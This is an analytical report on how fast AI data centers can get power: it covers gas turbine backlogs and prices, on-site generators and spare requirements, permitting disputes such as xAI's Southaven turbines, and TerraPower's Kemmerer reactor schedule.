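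Someone who orders now joins a longer queue. GE Vernova expected to have at least 125 GW under contract by the end of 2026. Output from 2027 to 2030 would cover 101 GW of that, and the other 24 GW would take up 80% of 2031 output, until about October. GE Vernova itself says "more than half" of its 2031 output will be sold by the end of 2026, so a few earlier slots may still be open. The wait for a new order hardly changes, from 56 months in mid-2026 to about 58 at the end of the year, because output is rising too.

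After delivery, the owner has to install and test the turbine. Newkirk and colleagues' schedule allows about 12 months for the work that has to wait for delivery, but Strazik said this could take 18 months for a heavy-duty machine. He said turbines that GE Vernova ships in 2030 and 2031 would be commissioned in 2032 and 2033. A plant whose turbine arrives in October 2031 would then open between October 2032 and April 2033. That is eight to 14 months later than the February 2032 opening in the earlier example, which assumed delivery in February 2031.

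Noble's estimate is earlier. He wrote in March 2026 that a turbine ordered then would, on average, start running in 2031. But that average appears to cover turbines of every size, and 70% of those sold in 2025 were under 100 MW. He says large turbines take more than five years to deliver, so one ordered in March 2026 would arrive in spring 2031 at the earliest and start running in 2032, after the owner had installed and tested it. An AI forecaster who used 2031 for a large new plant would probably be at least a year too early.

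Siemens Energy might be faster. It quotes a wait of about three years, so a turbine ordered now could arrive at the end of 2029 and be running by the end of 2030 or the middle of 2031, almost two years before a GE Vernova machine. However, its 69 GW of firm orders would take about four and a half years to ship at 15–16 GW a year. The three-year figure makes sense only if the company can keep up its recent pace of 6 GW a quarter, or if the figure applies only to certain models. These seem most likely to be medium-sized turbines, since Siemens Energy has added capacity for them. Womack reports that in April the company was already filling orders for 2030 and 2031. A developer planning on three years should get the date in writing for the exact model.

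The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of GE Vernova's queue can help AI companies by the end of 2030. A plant running by then needs its turbine to ship by the end of 2029 if installation and testing take 12 months, or by mid-2029 if they take 18. GE Vernova would ship 68–81 GW by those dates. If data centers get 20% of that, they would have 14–16 GW worldwide, less than a third of the 50 GW of AI capacity that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for the US alone. Turbines from other makers, turbines that utilities buy, and plants already running would add to this.

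### What turbines and plants cost

Published gas turbine prices differ by a factor of three or more, mainly because some cover only the turbine and others appear to cover a whole power plant. Noble writes that average gas turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, 1 GW would cost $3 billion.

Judging by GE Vernova's accounts, customers pay much less than that for the machine itself. In July the company had $88 billion of equipment on order, including $41 billion for its electrification business, which makes transformers and other grid equipment. The other $47 billion was for gas, wind and other power equipment. Even if all of it were for gas, the 53 GW of firm orders would average about $890 per kilowatt. The true average must be lower, and it includes steam turbines and other equipment for some combined-cycle plants. A price of about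 $600 per kilowatt for the turbine alone would be consistent with this limit.

New customers pay more than the average in the backlog. GE Vernova's orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20% more per kilowatt than those in the last quarter of 2025, partly because they included more small turbines and more combined-cycle equipment. But even a price 50% above $890 would be only about $1,330. So although Noble calls his figures turbine prices, they probably cover complete plants, including buildings, transformers and labor. Small turbines, which cost more per kilowatt, may raise his average, but they are unlikely to triple it.

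If Noble's figures are for whole plants, turbine prices can't account for most of the recent increase either. A 20% rise on a turbine that costs at most $890 per kilowatt adds less than $180 per kilowatt, while the plant's price rose by $1,000. The rest would have to come from other equipment, construction and contractors' margins.

### What else can delay a plant

Every large plant needs a transformer to raise the generator's voltage to that of the grid or the data center's main lines. Noble says that transformers also have long lead times. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, reports that in October GE Vernova's electrification business had $42.2 billion of equipment on order and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion. At that rate, the company would take about 2.7 years to deliver the backlog. This is only a rough guide, and the wait for a particular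 transformer could be quite different, because the backlog also includes switchgear and other equipment, and some of the revenue comes from services.

If transformers do take about 32 months (2.7 years), they shouldn't delay a plant that has to wait 58 months for its turbine. The owner could order the transformer two years after the turbine and still have it in time. The transformer wait is a bigger risk for someone who takes over an early turbine slot or buys smaller machines, which arrive sooner. More supply is coming. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova booked $800 million of US transformer orders, which it will fill from its factories around the world.

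A shortage of construction crews may be a more serious problem, because turbine deliveries are due to rise sharply. GE Vernova produced about 3 GW a quarter in early 2026 and plans 7.5 GW a quarter in 2030. Contractors around the world would then have to install two and a half times as much of its equipment each year, while also building for the customers of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Noble lists construction labor among the shortages. Strazik said that some customers are buying small aircraft-derived turbines to gain time while they line up contractors for the early 2030s. He also described talks about bringing in construction firms from Southeast Asia to build gas plants elsewhere.

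A missing pipeline can delay a project even before construction. GE Vernova wants to see a firm plan for the pipeline before it accepts a turbine order, so a developer without a plan may hold a reservation for a long time and be unable to convert it into an order. The developer can't wait for a turbine delivery date before starting on the pipeline, because a new pipeline takes about as long as the turbine.

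A developer can get an air permit well before the turbine arrives, unless opponents take the project to court or the developer changes the turbine model and has to redo the emissions studies.

### Whether new factories will shorten the wait

The makers have good reasons for expanding slowly. A collapse in AI spending could leave them with empty factories, and more than half of GE Vernova's 116 GW are reservations. Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its chief financial officer said in August that this doesn't mean the company wants to book twice as many orders right away. According to Jaffe, an analyst at BNP Paribas doubts that even GE Vernova's plan for 30 GW is certain and says it depends on firming up future orders.

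GE Vernova, at least, could afford to expand faster if it could get the castings and were willing to take the risk. Its customers' down payments fund the expansion, and most of the new machines fit into existing buildings. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October it doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion, Phillips reports.

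The risk is also smaller than it was in 2000. Noble argues that demand now comes from industry, electrification and the replacement of old plants, among other sources, as well as data centers. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year and attributes 70–80 GW of that to a base market that doesn't depend on data centers. The factories will also have other work if orders fall. GE Vernova has 325 of its largest turbines, the HA model, in operation or under contract, including 130 in operation. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years, so by the mid-2030s the company expects to use some of its new capacity for parts and repairs, which would leave less for new turbines.

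More suppliers are entering the US market, including the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia, which is returning to it (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A fourth supplier gives buyers more delivery slots, and it might deliver sooner than the big three if its order book is short. But Ansaldo also needs cast and coated blades, so if it buys parts from the same suppliers as other makers, some of its turbines will replace theirs instead of adding to the total. Strazik thinks supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines will be fairly balanced over the next six years, and says it's harder to predict how many small machines will reach the market.

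Whether the wait gets shorter depends more on new orders than on new factories. GE Vernova signed contracts for 8, 9 and 12 GW in the first three quarters of 2025. That December, GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it would sign contracts for somewhere in the low 20s of GW in the fourth. In the second quarter of 2026 it signed another 20 GW, about four times what it can now build in a quarter. If it signed only 30 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, well under half that pace, it would still end 2030 with 144 GW under contract, assuming it started 2027 with 125 GW and shipped 101 GW over the four years. Building 30 GW a year, it would need almost five years to clear that backlog. If it signed 15 GW a year instead, the wait would fall to just under three years.

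Growth in turbine orders shows some signs of easing. GE Vernova needs only 19 GW of new contracts in the second half of 2026 to expand its queue from 116 GW to 125 GW while shipping 10 GW, and it signed more than that in the second quarter alone. It calls the 125 GW target a minimum, though, and may well beat it. The Industrial Info Resources headline *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* also points to a slowdown. But Phillips reports that orders across the whole company rose 96% in the third quarter, to $29.3 billion. Both reports can be right because the dollar figure includes grid equipment and reservations that customers have turned into orders, neither of which lengthens the turbine queue.

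The planned expansion will make little difference to AI forecasts that end in 2030, beyond the deliveries already in the queue. Turbines built with the extra capacity that GE Vernova plans for 2030 would start running in 2031 or 2032. A faster expansion could help only if the castings arrived by about 2028, so suppliers would have to start preparing almost immediately. A developer who needs a large turbine before then has to find a slot that another customer is giving up.

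## Smaller gas generators built at the data center

Developers who won't wait until the 2030s for a heavy-duty turbine can build a power plant from many smaller machines. By mid-2026 the energy-data company Cleanview had found 59 US data centers with plans for on-site power. Only one of those plans included heavy-duty turbines, according to Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*.

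### The machines and how long they take

An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground and connected to a generator. Industrial turbines are small turbines designed for use on land. They run cooler, which makes them cheaper to maintain but slower to start. Piston engines work like car engines, though a large one can be 14 meters long. Fuel cells get electricity from a chemical reaction between natural gas and oxygen, without burning the gas. Developers can also rent mobile units, which are turbines or engines on trailers.

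Most of the figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Machine | Unit size | Efficiency | Wait from order | Installed price per kW | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | About 33–40% | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi |
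| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | Usually a little lower | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | Siemens Energy, Caterpillar's Solar Turbines |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | Better than turbines at part load | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | Caterpillar, Jenbacher, Wärtsilä |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 49–57% | Varies with order size | $3,000–4,000 | Bloom Energy |
| Rented mobile unit | Up to 35 MW | Depends on the machine | Weeks, if one is free | Rental | VoltaGrid, Solaris |

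Pandey and colleagues say that a large combined-cycle plant is over 60% efficient, and that the steam stage makes it 50–80% more efficient than a simple-cycle turbine. This implies that the turbine alone is 33–40% efficient. The prices are a year old and probably too low now, given the rise in turbine prices Noble reported.

Small turbines usually take two to four weeks to install. The larger piston engines are much heavier and can take ten months to install, after 12 to 18 months in the factory. An owner who ordered them in December 2026 would have power by about April 2029, at least three and a half years before a new GE Vernova heavy-duty turbine would be running.

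The wait for small turbines has probably grown since Noble put it at 18 to 36 months. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI and others, ordered 29 aircraft-derived turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and June 2025. By the end of 2025 it had bought every turbine it could get, Thomas reports, and it placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reported in September 2026 that turbines had sold out and that the first free slots were after 2030. It gives no separate date for small turbines, but if they are included, a new buyer would wait four years or more.

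Buyers have responded by switching to piston engines. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* puts the wait for these at one to three years. Engine makers can expand faster than turbine makers because utilities buy few of these engines and most of the parts are ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. But a single 2.3 GW order for Oracle's data centers in Texas equals eight months of INNIO's 2025 output. Holbrook and colleagues counted about 20 GW of new orders for all types of on-site AI power between April and June 2026. If orders continue at that pace, the wait for engines will probably lengthen too.

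Fuel cells can be faster for a site of a few hundred megawatts. The cloud company Nebius signed a contract with Bloom Energy in May 2026 for 328 MW of fuel cells and expected to start using them the same year. Bloom was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026 and aimed to reach 2 GW a year by December, so a gigawatt-scale order could take much longer.

### How many spares an off-grid site needs

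A data center without a grid connection has to provide its own spare generators. Suppose a site needs 200 MW, including cooling, and uses 20 MW units, so ten must be working at all times. If each unit is out of service 5% of the time for repairs or maintenance, and the outages are independent, a site with only ten units would have all of them working about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

With one spare, the site has full power whenever no more than one of its 11 units is out:

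0.95¹¹ + 11 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.569 + 0.329 = 0.898, or about 90%.

Each additional spare generator lets the site tolerate one more outage. The table shows the share of the year that the site has full power at three outage rates.

| Spares | Units out 2% of the time | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 59.9% | 34.9% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 89.8% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 99.85% | 98.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
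| 4 | Over 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.1% |
| 5 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.95% |

The US grid has supplied power an average of 99.93% of the time over the past ten years, according to Pandey and colleagues, which leaves about six hours a year without power. To match that, the site needs three spare generators if each unit is out 2% of the time, four at 5% and six at 10%. At 5%, it has to buy 280 MW of generators to supply 200 MW.

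Smaller units need less spare capacity. At the same 5% outage rate, the site could match the grid with 48 units of 5 MW, or 240 MW in total. With 100 MW units, it would need four, or 400 MW. This is one reason off-grid developers avoid heavy-duty turbines, each of which can produce more than 400 MW. However, small units require more maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a 2 GW plant made of 5 MW engines would need about 40 services a week.

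They also describe a 200 MW site with nine 30 MW aircraft-derived turbines, seven running and two spare. By the formula above, that site matches the grid's reliability only if each turbine is out of service no more than about 2% of the time. At 5%, the site would be short of full power for about 73 hours a year. Hot weather also reduces a turbine's output, so a site in the American Southwest might need 10 or 11 turbines.

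Owners can schedule maintenance so that two units are rarely out together, which makes the formula too pessimistic. But it is also too optimistic, because a cut in the gas supply or a fault in the control system can stop every unit at once, however many spares there are.

Many AI companies now accept less reliable power. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to have power 99% of the time, with no backup generators, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). If each generator is out 5% of the time, the 200 MW site needs three spares instead of four to reach 99%, which saves $34–40 million at the table's prices for piston engines.

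OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of generators for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Most of the 64% difference is for cooling on the hottest days. Only 10–17% is for spares, which is plausible for a plant with more than 500 small engines.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI began bringing in rented gas generators for its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024. By early September they were powering the first group of chips, Thomas reports. The generators included 34 of VoltaGrid's truck-mounted engine systems and 16 MW turbines from Solaris. Renting let xAI skip the factory queue, but only because the two companies already had machines available.

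The generators had trouble keeping up with the chips' power demand, which Holbrook and colleagues report jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Such jumps can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries to smooth the load. A satellite image showed 720 Megapacks at the Memphis hub by July 2026, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*.

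For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Tennessee and most of the generators just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site there in July 2025. That month the Mississippi regulator told the company that its turbines didn't need air permits, because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. The first turbines arrived in August. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

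The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act. It claims that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines without permits, with a total capacity of 495 MW, and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides (NOx, a main cause of smog) a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP wants pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

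The plant kept growing while the case went on. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that by July state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, and that the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW. Neighbors complained of a constant drone that kept children awake. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a newer allegation of over 5,000 tons of NOx a year. That is about three times the first figure, probably because of the extra turbines.

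xAI, now part of SpaceX, argued that it had relied on the state's exemption. The US Justice Department asked the court to end the case, saying that a shutdown would threaten national security. The court refused that request on October 19, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request for a dismissal. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. The case continues.

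In July the company agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The permanent plant alone would then give it about 575 MW less capacity than it had in July. A new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility, may make up the difference. The connection is now in place, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid*. Elon Musk said on November 29 that it would add almost 1 GW, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not confirmed any amount and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Musk has also announced two more data centers at Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*), so the site will need still more power.

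Other developers can't count on matching xAI's schedule. A federal rule from January 2026 confirms that all but very small turbines must meet emission standards even when they are portable, so the exemption for temporary equipment now applies only to piston engines. Rental fleets are also limited.

### Sites that ordered new machines

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a better guide for a developer who has to buy equipment. Crusoe, which built the campus, placed its first turbine order with GE Vernova in December 2024 and finished a 360 MW plant 13 months later, in January 2026. However, it placed that order before the rush of 2025. The plant has five turbines from GE Vernova and five from Solar Turbines, and it lets OpenAI train models while the campus waits for its full grid connection.

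The Monarch campus in West Virginia started in 2026. Its power developer ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar piston engines that January, for delivery eight to 19 months later, between September 2026 and August 2027. Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have agreed a deal for 1.35 GW of the campus. The campus will have no grid connection and is expected to have power by 2027. Thomas is cautious about that date because nobody has run these engines at anything near this scale.

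Developers are still ordering generators. In December 2026, the Houston company ERock agreed to supply them for a 486 MW data center campus in Texas (Proctor, 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*). Meta's El Paso data center will use ERock's 450-kilowatt generators. Supplying 486 MW would take 1,080 generators of that size.

### How much developers have planned and built

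In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 data centers that planned 56 GW of on-site power, roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity. News reports, including one by E&E News, rounded this share to a third. By mid-2026 the total had risen to about 90 GW at 59 sites, but its share of planned capacity had fallen to a little over 25%.

Very little of this exists. Thomas gives the status of each part in mid-2026:

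| Status | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI had about three-quarters of the operating capacity. Thomas expects about 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027. The upper figure requires every project with a signed tenant to open on time. Even 13 GW, some of it spares, is only about a quarter of the 50 GW of US AI data centers that Dean expected by then.

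SemiAnalysis is more optimistic. In June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues there forecast that on-site generators could supply 40 GW or more by 2028 and would power well over half of the data centers that open from 2028 on. Their main reason is that the US grid gains only about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, while they expect 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone. The consultancy McKinsey had earlier estimated that on-site power would meet 25–33% of the growth in data center demand to 2030. Latitude Media calculated in October 2025 that this would be at most 33 GW.

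Equipment orders give the SemiAnalysis forecast some support. Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power by September 2026. At the Shackelford County ratio, 75 GW of generators would supply about 46 GW of computing equipment, if all the generators arrived and went into service.

40 GW by the end of 2028 still looks too high. In Cleanview's data, all the projects that had permits, were under construction or were running in mid-2026 add up to 35.6 GW. If 5 to 13 GW is running at the end of 2027, developers would have to add 27 to 35 GW in 2028 to reach 40 GW. That is at least nine times the total Thomas expects to be running at the end of 2026. A forecaster could reasonably move the 40 GW to 2029 or 2030.

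The two firms' figures measure different things. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing equipment at the end of 2026, while Cleanview's 3 GW is the capacity of the generators. Running 3 GW of computing equipment normally takes more than 4 GW of generators, so SemiAnalysis must be counting some plants that Cleanview leaves out, or sites that run partly on grid power.

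### Bridge power and permanent power

At Abilene and Memphis, on-site generators provide "bridge" power, which runs a data center until its grid connection is ready. The generators can then become the backup supply, or the owner can move them to another site. A bridge plant can have fewer spare generators if the data center mainly trains models, since a training run can restart from a saved point after an interruption.

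A permanent off-grid plant needs its own spares for as long as it runs. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the regional grid. Meta's El Paso generators, by contrast, will run off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's system. In Texas, new rules let a data center with its own new generators connect a larger load than the power lines could otherwise support, if it accepts a cap on its use of the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW site might agree never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid.

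Most of these plants seem likely to run only until the campus can get grid power. Amazon's cloud business said in 2025 that its goal was to "get back to being grid-tied", according to Latitude Media, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also say that most on-site plants are temporary. A forecast that adds on-site and grid capacity together can therefore count the same campus twice. A temporary plant also only postpones the need for grid power, so a campus that opens on rented turbines in 2027 may still need a gigawatt from the grid in 2030.

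### Costs, permits and pipelines

On-site power usually costs more than grid power because the owner has to buy spares and a simple-cycle turbine burns 50–80% more gas per megawatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. Its carbon dioxide emissions are higher by the same proportion. CSIS noted in 2025 that xAI's rented generators had far higher unit costs than large grid plants.

Developers reply that a delay would cost them more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant for 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, and that an AI company could earn that back in 20 days by selling access to its models. At Thomas's much lower revenue figure of $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, it would take about five months. Both comparisons make the plant look like a better investment than it is, because the same revenue also has to pay for the chips, which cost several times as much.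 The comparisons apply best to a company that already has chips but no power for them.

Air permits can take a year or more, even in Texas. A simple-cycle plant faces a full federal review, which may add years, if it could emit more than 250 tons of a single pollutant a year when running at full output. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that turbines or engines with good pollution controls, emitting 0.1 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, reach that threshold at about 259 MW. A gigawatt plant with the same controls would emit almost four times the threshold amount.

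Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, tried to stay below the limit. In November 2025 its developers applied for permits for two separate gas plants, each limited to just under 250 tons. The state objected that it couldn't enforce limits set so close to the threshold, and the developers lowered them to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, they withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 92% less NOx. But the state's supreme court halted the new permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume.

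Fuel cells have faced fewer obstacles elsewhere. Texas authorized a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in January 2026, less than a month after receiving the application. Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't show whether the project has a tenant, financing or gas.

Jupiter also has no gas yet. Its pipeline was due in August 2026, but that date passed before regulators had approved a route. The pipeline company now says it will be ready in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May, and expect the full 2.45 GW to be running in mid-2028. Developers in Texas can often avoid this problem by building a pipeline themselves, since they need approval from only one state agency for most of the work. Even there, gas supply can lag far behind permitting. The Nexus Hubbard campus applied for a permit for 5.2 GW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750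 MW.

Some buyers will never install the generators they ordered. Holbrook and colleagues found that some had paid deposits on turbines without having a data center to use them, and that a market for reselling their places in line is growing. In one sale, the new buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included, to get a turbine in about two years instead of five. A canceled project can therefore help another developer open a data center sooner. The new owner still needs a site with a gas supply and an air permit that covers the turbine.

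## Advanced reactors: licensing, fuel and construction

Advanced reactors have new designs, are usually smaller than existing reactors, and often use a coolant other than water. The first utility-scale US plant of this kind, developed by TerraPower, is due to enter commercial operation in 2031, probably a year or more before a heavy-duty gas turbine ordered today would be running. But TerraPower won federal backing for the plant in 2020, and a company that orders a second one now will have to repeat most of the same steps.

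### The steps to commercial operation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, licenses commercial reactors. The developers TerraPower and X-energy are using a two-step route, in which a construction permit lets the owner build the plant and a separate operating license lets it load fuel and run the reactor. The NRC can also grant both approvals in one combined license, as it did in 2018 for the large Turkey Point 7 reactor, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. The two-step route suits a new design because engineers can finish the details during construction, but the owner faces a second safety review after spending most of the money.

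Developers spend years on the design before the NRC's formal review begins. Wilson (2026), in *Advanced Reactor Landscape*, counts more than 60 meetings between TerraPower and the NRC before the company applied for its permit. X-energy began similar talks about its reactor in 2018, seven years before the application for its first US plant.

The owner then decides whether to invest. A permit doesn't oblige anyone to build, and a board may want a finished design and firm prices before it commits billions of dollars. Nuclear construction starts when crews pour the first concrete for the reactor building, although they can work on other parts of the site earlier. The owner applies for the operating license during construction. Once the NRC grants it, operators load the fuel, bring the reactor to criticality (the point at which it sustains a chain reaction) and test it at gradually higher output.

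The table shows how far the two leading projects have come.

| Step | Kemmerer (TerraPower) | Long Mott (X-energy and Dow) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal award | October 2020 | October 2020, for an earlier site |
| Permit application | March 2024 | March 2025 |
| Construction permit | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Investment decision | Made | Preliminary decision expected in 2027 |
| First nuclear concrete | Planned by 2027 | Later this decade, if Dow approves |
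| Operating license application | Planned by March 2028 | No date |
| Fuel loading | Planned for 2030 | No date |
| Commercial operation | Planned for 2031 | Early 2030s |

### What the reforms shortened

Congress told the NRC in 2019 and 2024 to create more flexible rules for new designs and meet tighter deadlines. In 2025 an executive order set an 18-month limit for reviewing new construction permit applications. These changes have had a large effect on permits. The NRC (2026) counts Long Mott's permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year.

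The NRC originally planned 27 months for Kemmerer's safety review and finished it in about 18. Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026) reports that the environmental review took 16 months, eight fewer than planned. The commissioners approved the permit in March 2026, almost 22 months after the NRC accepted the application and 24 months after TerraPower submitted it. People often quote 18 months as the time to get the permit, but that figure covers only the safety review.

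Long Mott was faster, with acceptance and review taking about 20 months when X-energy had expected up to 30. A shorter environmental review accounted for part of the difference. The NRC normally prepares a full impact statement for a new reactor, but for Long Mott it made only a preliminary assessment and found no significant impact, according to Nuclear News' *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026). The plant would stand on an existing industrial site, so a developer with an undeveloped site may not get the shorter review.

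The NRC also let TerraPower start work on the turbines and heat-storage tanks before it finished reviewing the reactor. This was possible because the design places them well away from the reactor building.

None of this has brought Kemmerer's opening forward. Power Magazine reported that, before the NRC sped up its review, TerraPower expected its permit in late 2026, fuel loading in 2030 and commercial operation in 2031. The permit came about nine months early, but the other two dates did not change. Evidently, either permitting was not on the critical path or other work has since used up the time saved.

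The reforms can do little to speed up the steps that come after the permit. Developers still need enriched uranium, a contractor and a board willing to invest, and crews still have to build and test the plant. The effect on operating licenses is harder to judge, because neither TerraPower nor Dow has applied for one yet. Nobody knows whether the NRC will review a finished advanced reactor of commercial size as quickly as it reviewed the plans.

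### Kemmerer: from 2028 to 2031

Liquid sodium carries heat out of TerraPower's Natrium reactor, and tanks of molten salt store it until the plant needs it to make steam. The reactor produces a steady 345 MW of electricity. With stored heat, the plant can deliver 500 MW for about five and a half hours, but it then has to run below 345 MW to refill the tanks. Each Natrium plant can therefore supply a steady data center load of up to 345 MW.

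In October 2020 the Department of Energy chose TerraPower's Natrium reactor and X-energy's reactor for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which aimed to have both running within seven years. A year later TerraPower picked a site near a retiring coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and planned to begin commercial operation in 2028. It expected to apply for a construction permit in mid-2023.

Power Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) reports that TerraPower's partners confirmed in April 2023 that the target had moved to 2030, mainly because of doubts about fuel. The company applied for its permit in March 2024, about nine months later than planned, and broke ground on the non-nuclear parts that June. By November 2025 the target was 2031. TerraPower announced the official start of construction on April 23, 2026, seven weeks after the NRC approved the permit.

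Some reports still give 2030 as the completion date for TerraPower's Natrium reactor. That date may refer to the end of construction, because *TerraPower Natrium Reactor on the Grid by 2031* (Yurman, 2025) describes a schedule in which the company loads fuel in 2030 and sells power in 2031. TerraPower planned to pour the first nuclear concrete by 2027 and be ready for fuel 36 months later. If it pours the concrete in 2027, it would be ready for fuel between January and December 2030, depending on the month it starts. A December date would leave at most 12 months for testing if the plant is to open in 2031.

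TerraPower has told the NRC that it expects to complete construction by February 2031. That date may be cautious for legal purposes, but if construction does finish then, the company can't load fuel in 2030 and would have only ten months left in 2031 for loading and testing.

The schedule for the operating license also leaves little room for delay. TerraPower aims to apply by March 2028. If the NRC approves the application in 24 months, as it did for the construction permit, TerraPower would get the license in March 2030, nine months before the latest date for loading fuel that year. TerraPower's first application was about nine months late, and another delay of that length would use up that margin.

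Bechtel, the lead contractor on TerraPower's Kemmerer project, left in September 2026. It had been TerraPower's partner on the project since 2020 and had finished the last large reactors built in the United States. It had worked at Kemmerer under an early phase of the contract, before taking on full responsibility for engineering, procurement and construction. The two companies failed to agree on terms for the next phase, according to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo After Contractor Backs* (Meadows, 2026). The split became public when Bechtel filed a layoff notice covering about 200 employees, according to *Bechtel splits with Bill Gates-backed nuclear project, files layoff notice* (Thibault, 2026).

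TerraPower says Bechtel's withdrawal as lead contractor won't delay its Natrium plant, which it still expects to enter service in 2031 (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*). The company told World Nuclear News that subcontractors already on the site would keep to the current schedule while it sought new bids for the main contract (*Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). Bechtel is staying to finish a building for testing the sodium systems.

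Work can probably continue for some months, because excavation is under way and by February 2025 TerraPower had ordered all the equipment with long manufacturing times, including the reactor vessel. But someone has to take responsibility for the reactor building before the main nuclear work starts. TerraPower had not named a new contractor by mid-October, and any new contractor will want to check Bechtel's plans and prices before giving a guarantee.

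Hyundai Engineering & Construction is an obvious candidate. Nuclear News' *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026) reports that the South Korean company agreed in August 2026 to build up to eight Natrium reactors, with guarantees on completion, price and performance. It isn't clear whether the agreement covers Kemmerer, but TerraPower's plan to invite new bids suggests it doesn't.

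The dispute has also delayed plans for housing. The project will need about 1,600 workers at its peak, in a town of about 2,400 people. Bechtel was considering about seven proposals for temporary housing when it left. Meadows reports that the mayor understood Bechtel would pass them to its successor but had no confirmation. The problem is solvable, and the city has been adding sites for trailers. But workers can't arrive in large numbers until the housing is arranged.

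The cost estimate is another reason for caution. In November 2021, TerraPower put the price at about $4 billion, with the government paying up to half. For 345 MW, that is about $11,600 per kilowatt. News reports still used the $4 billion figure in October 2026. After five years of inflation it is probably too low, and the new bids will be a better guide. If they are much higher, TerraPower will need time to raise the difference.

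Opening in 2031 is therefore still possible, but it looks more like the earliest date than the most likely one. A forecaster who is counting on the power in a particular year can watch for a signed main contract and the first nuclear concrete in 2027. If the concrete is not poured until 2028, TerraPower's own 36-month schedule puts fuel loading in 2031 and makes 2032 the more likely opening year.

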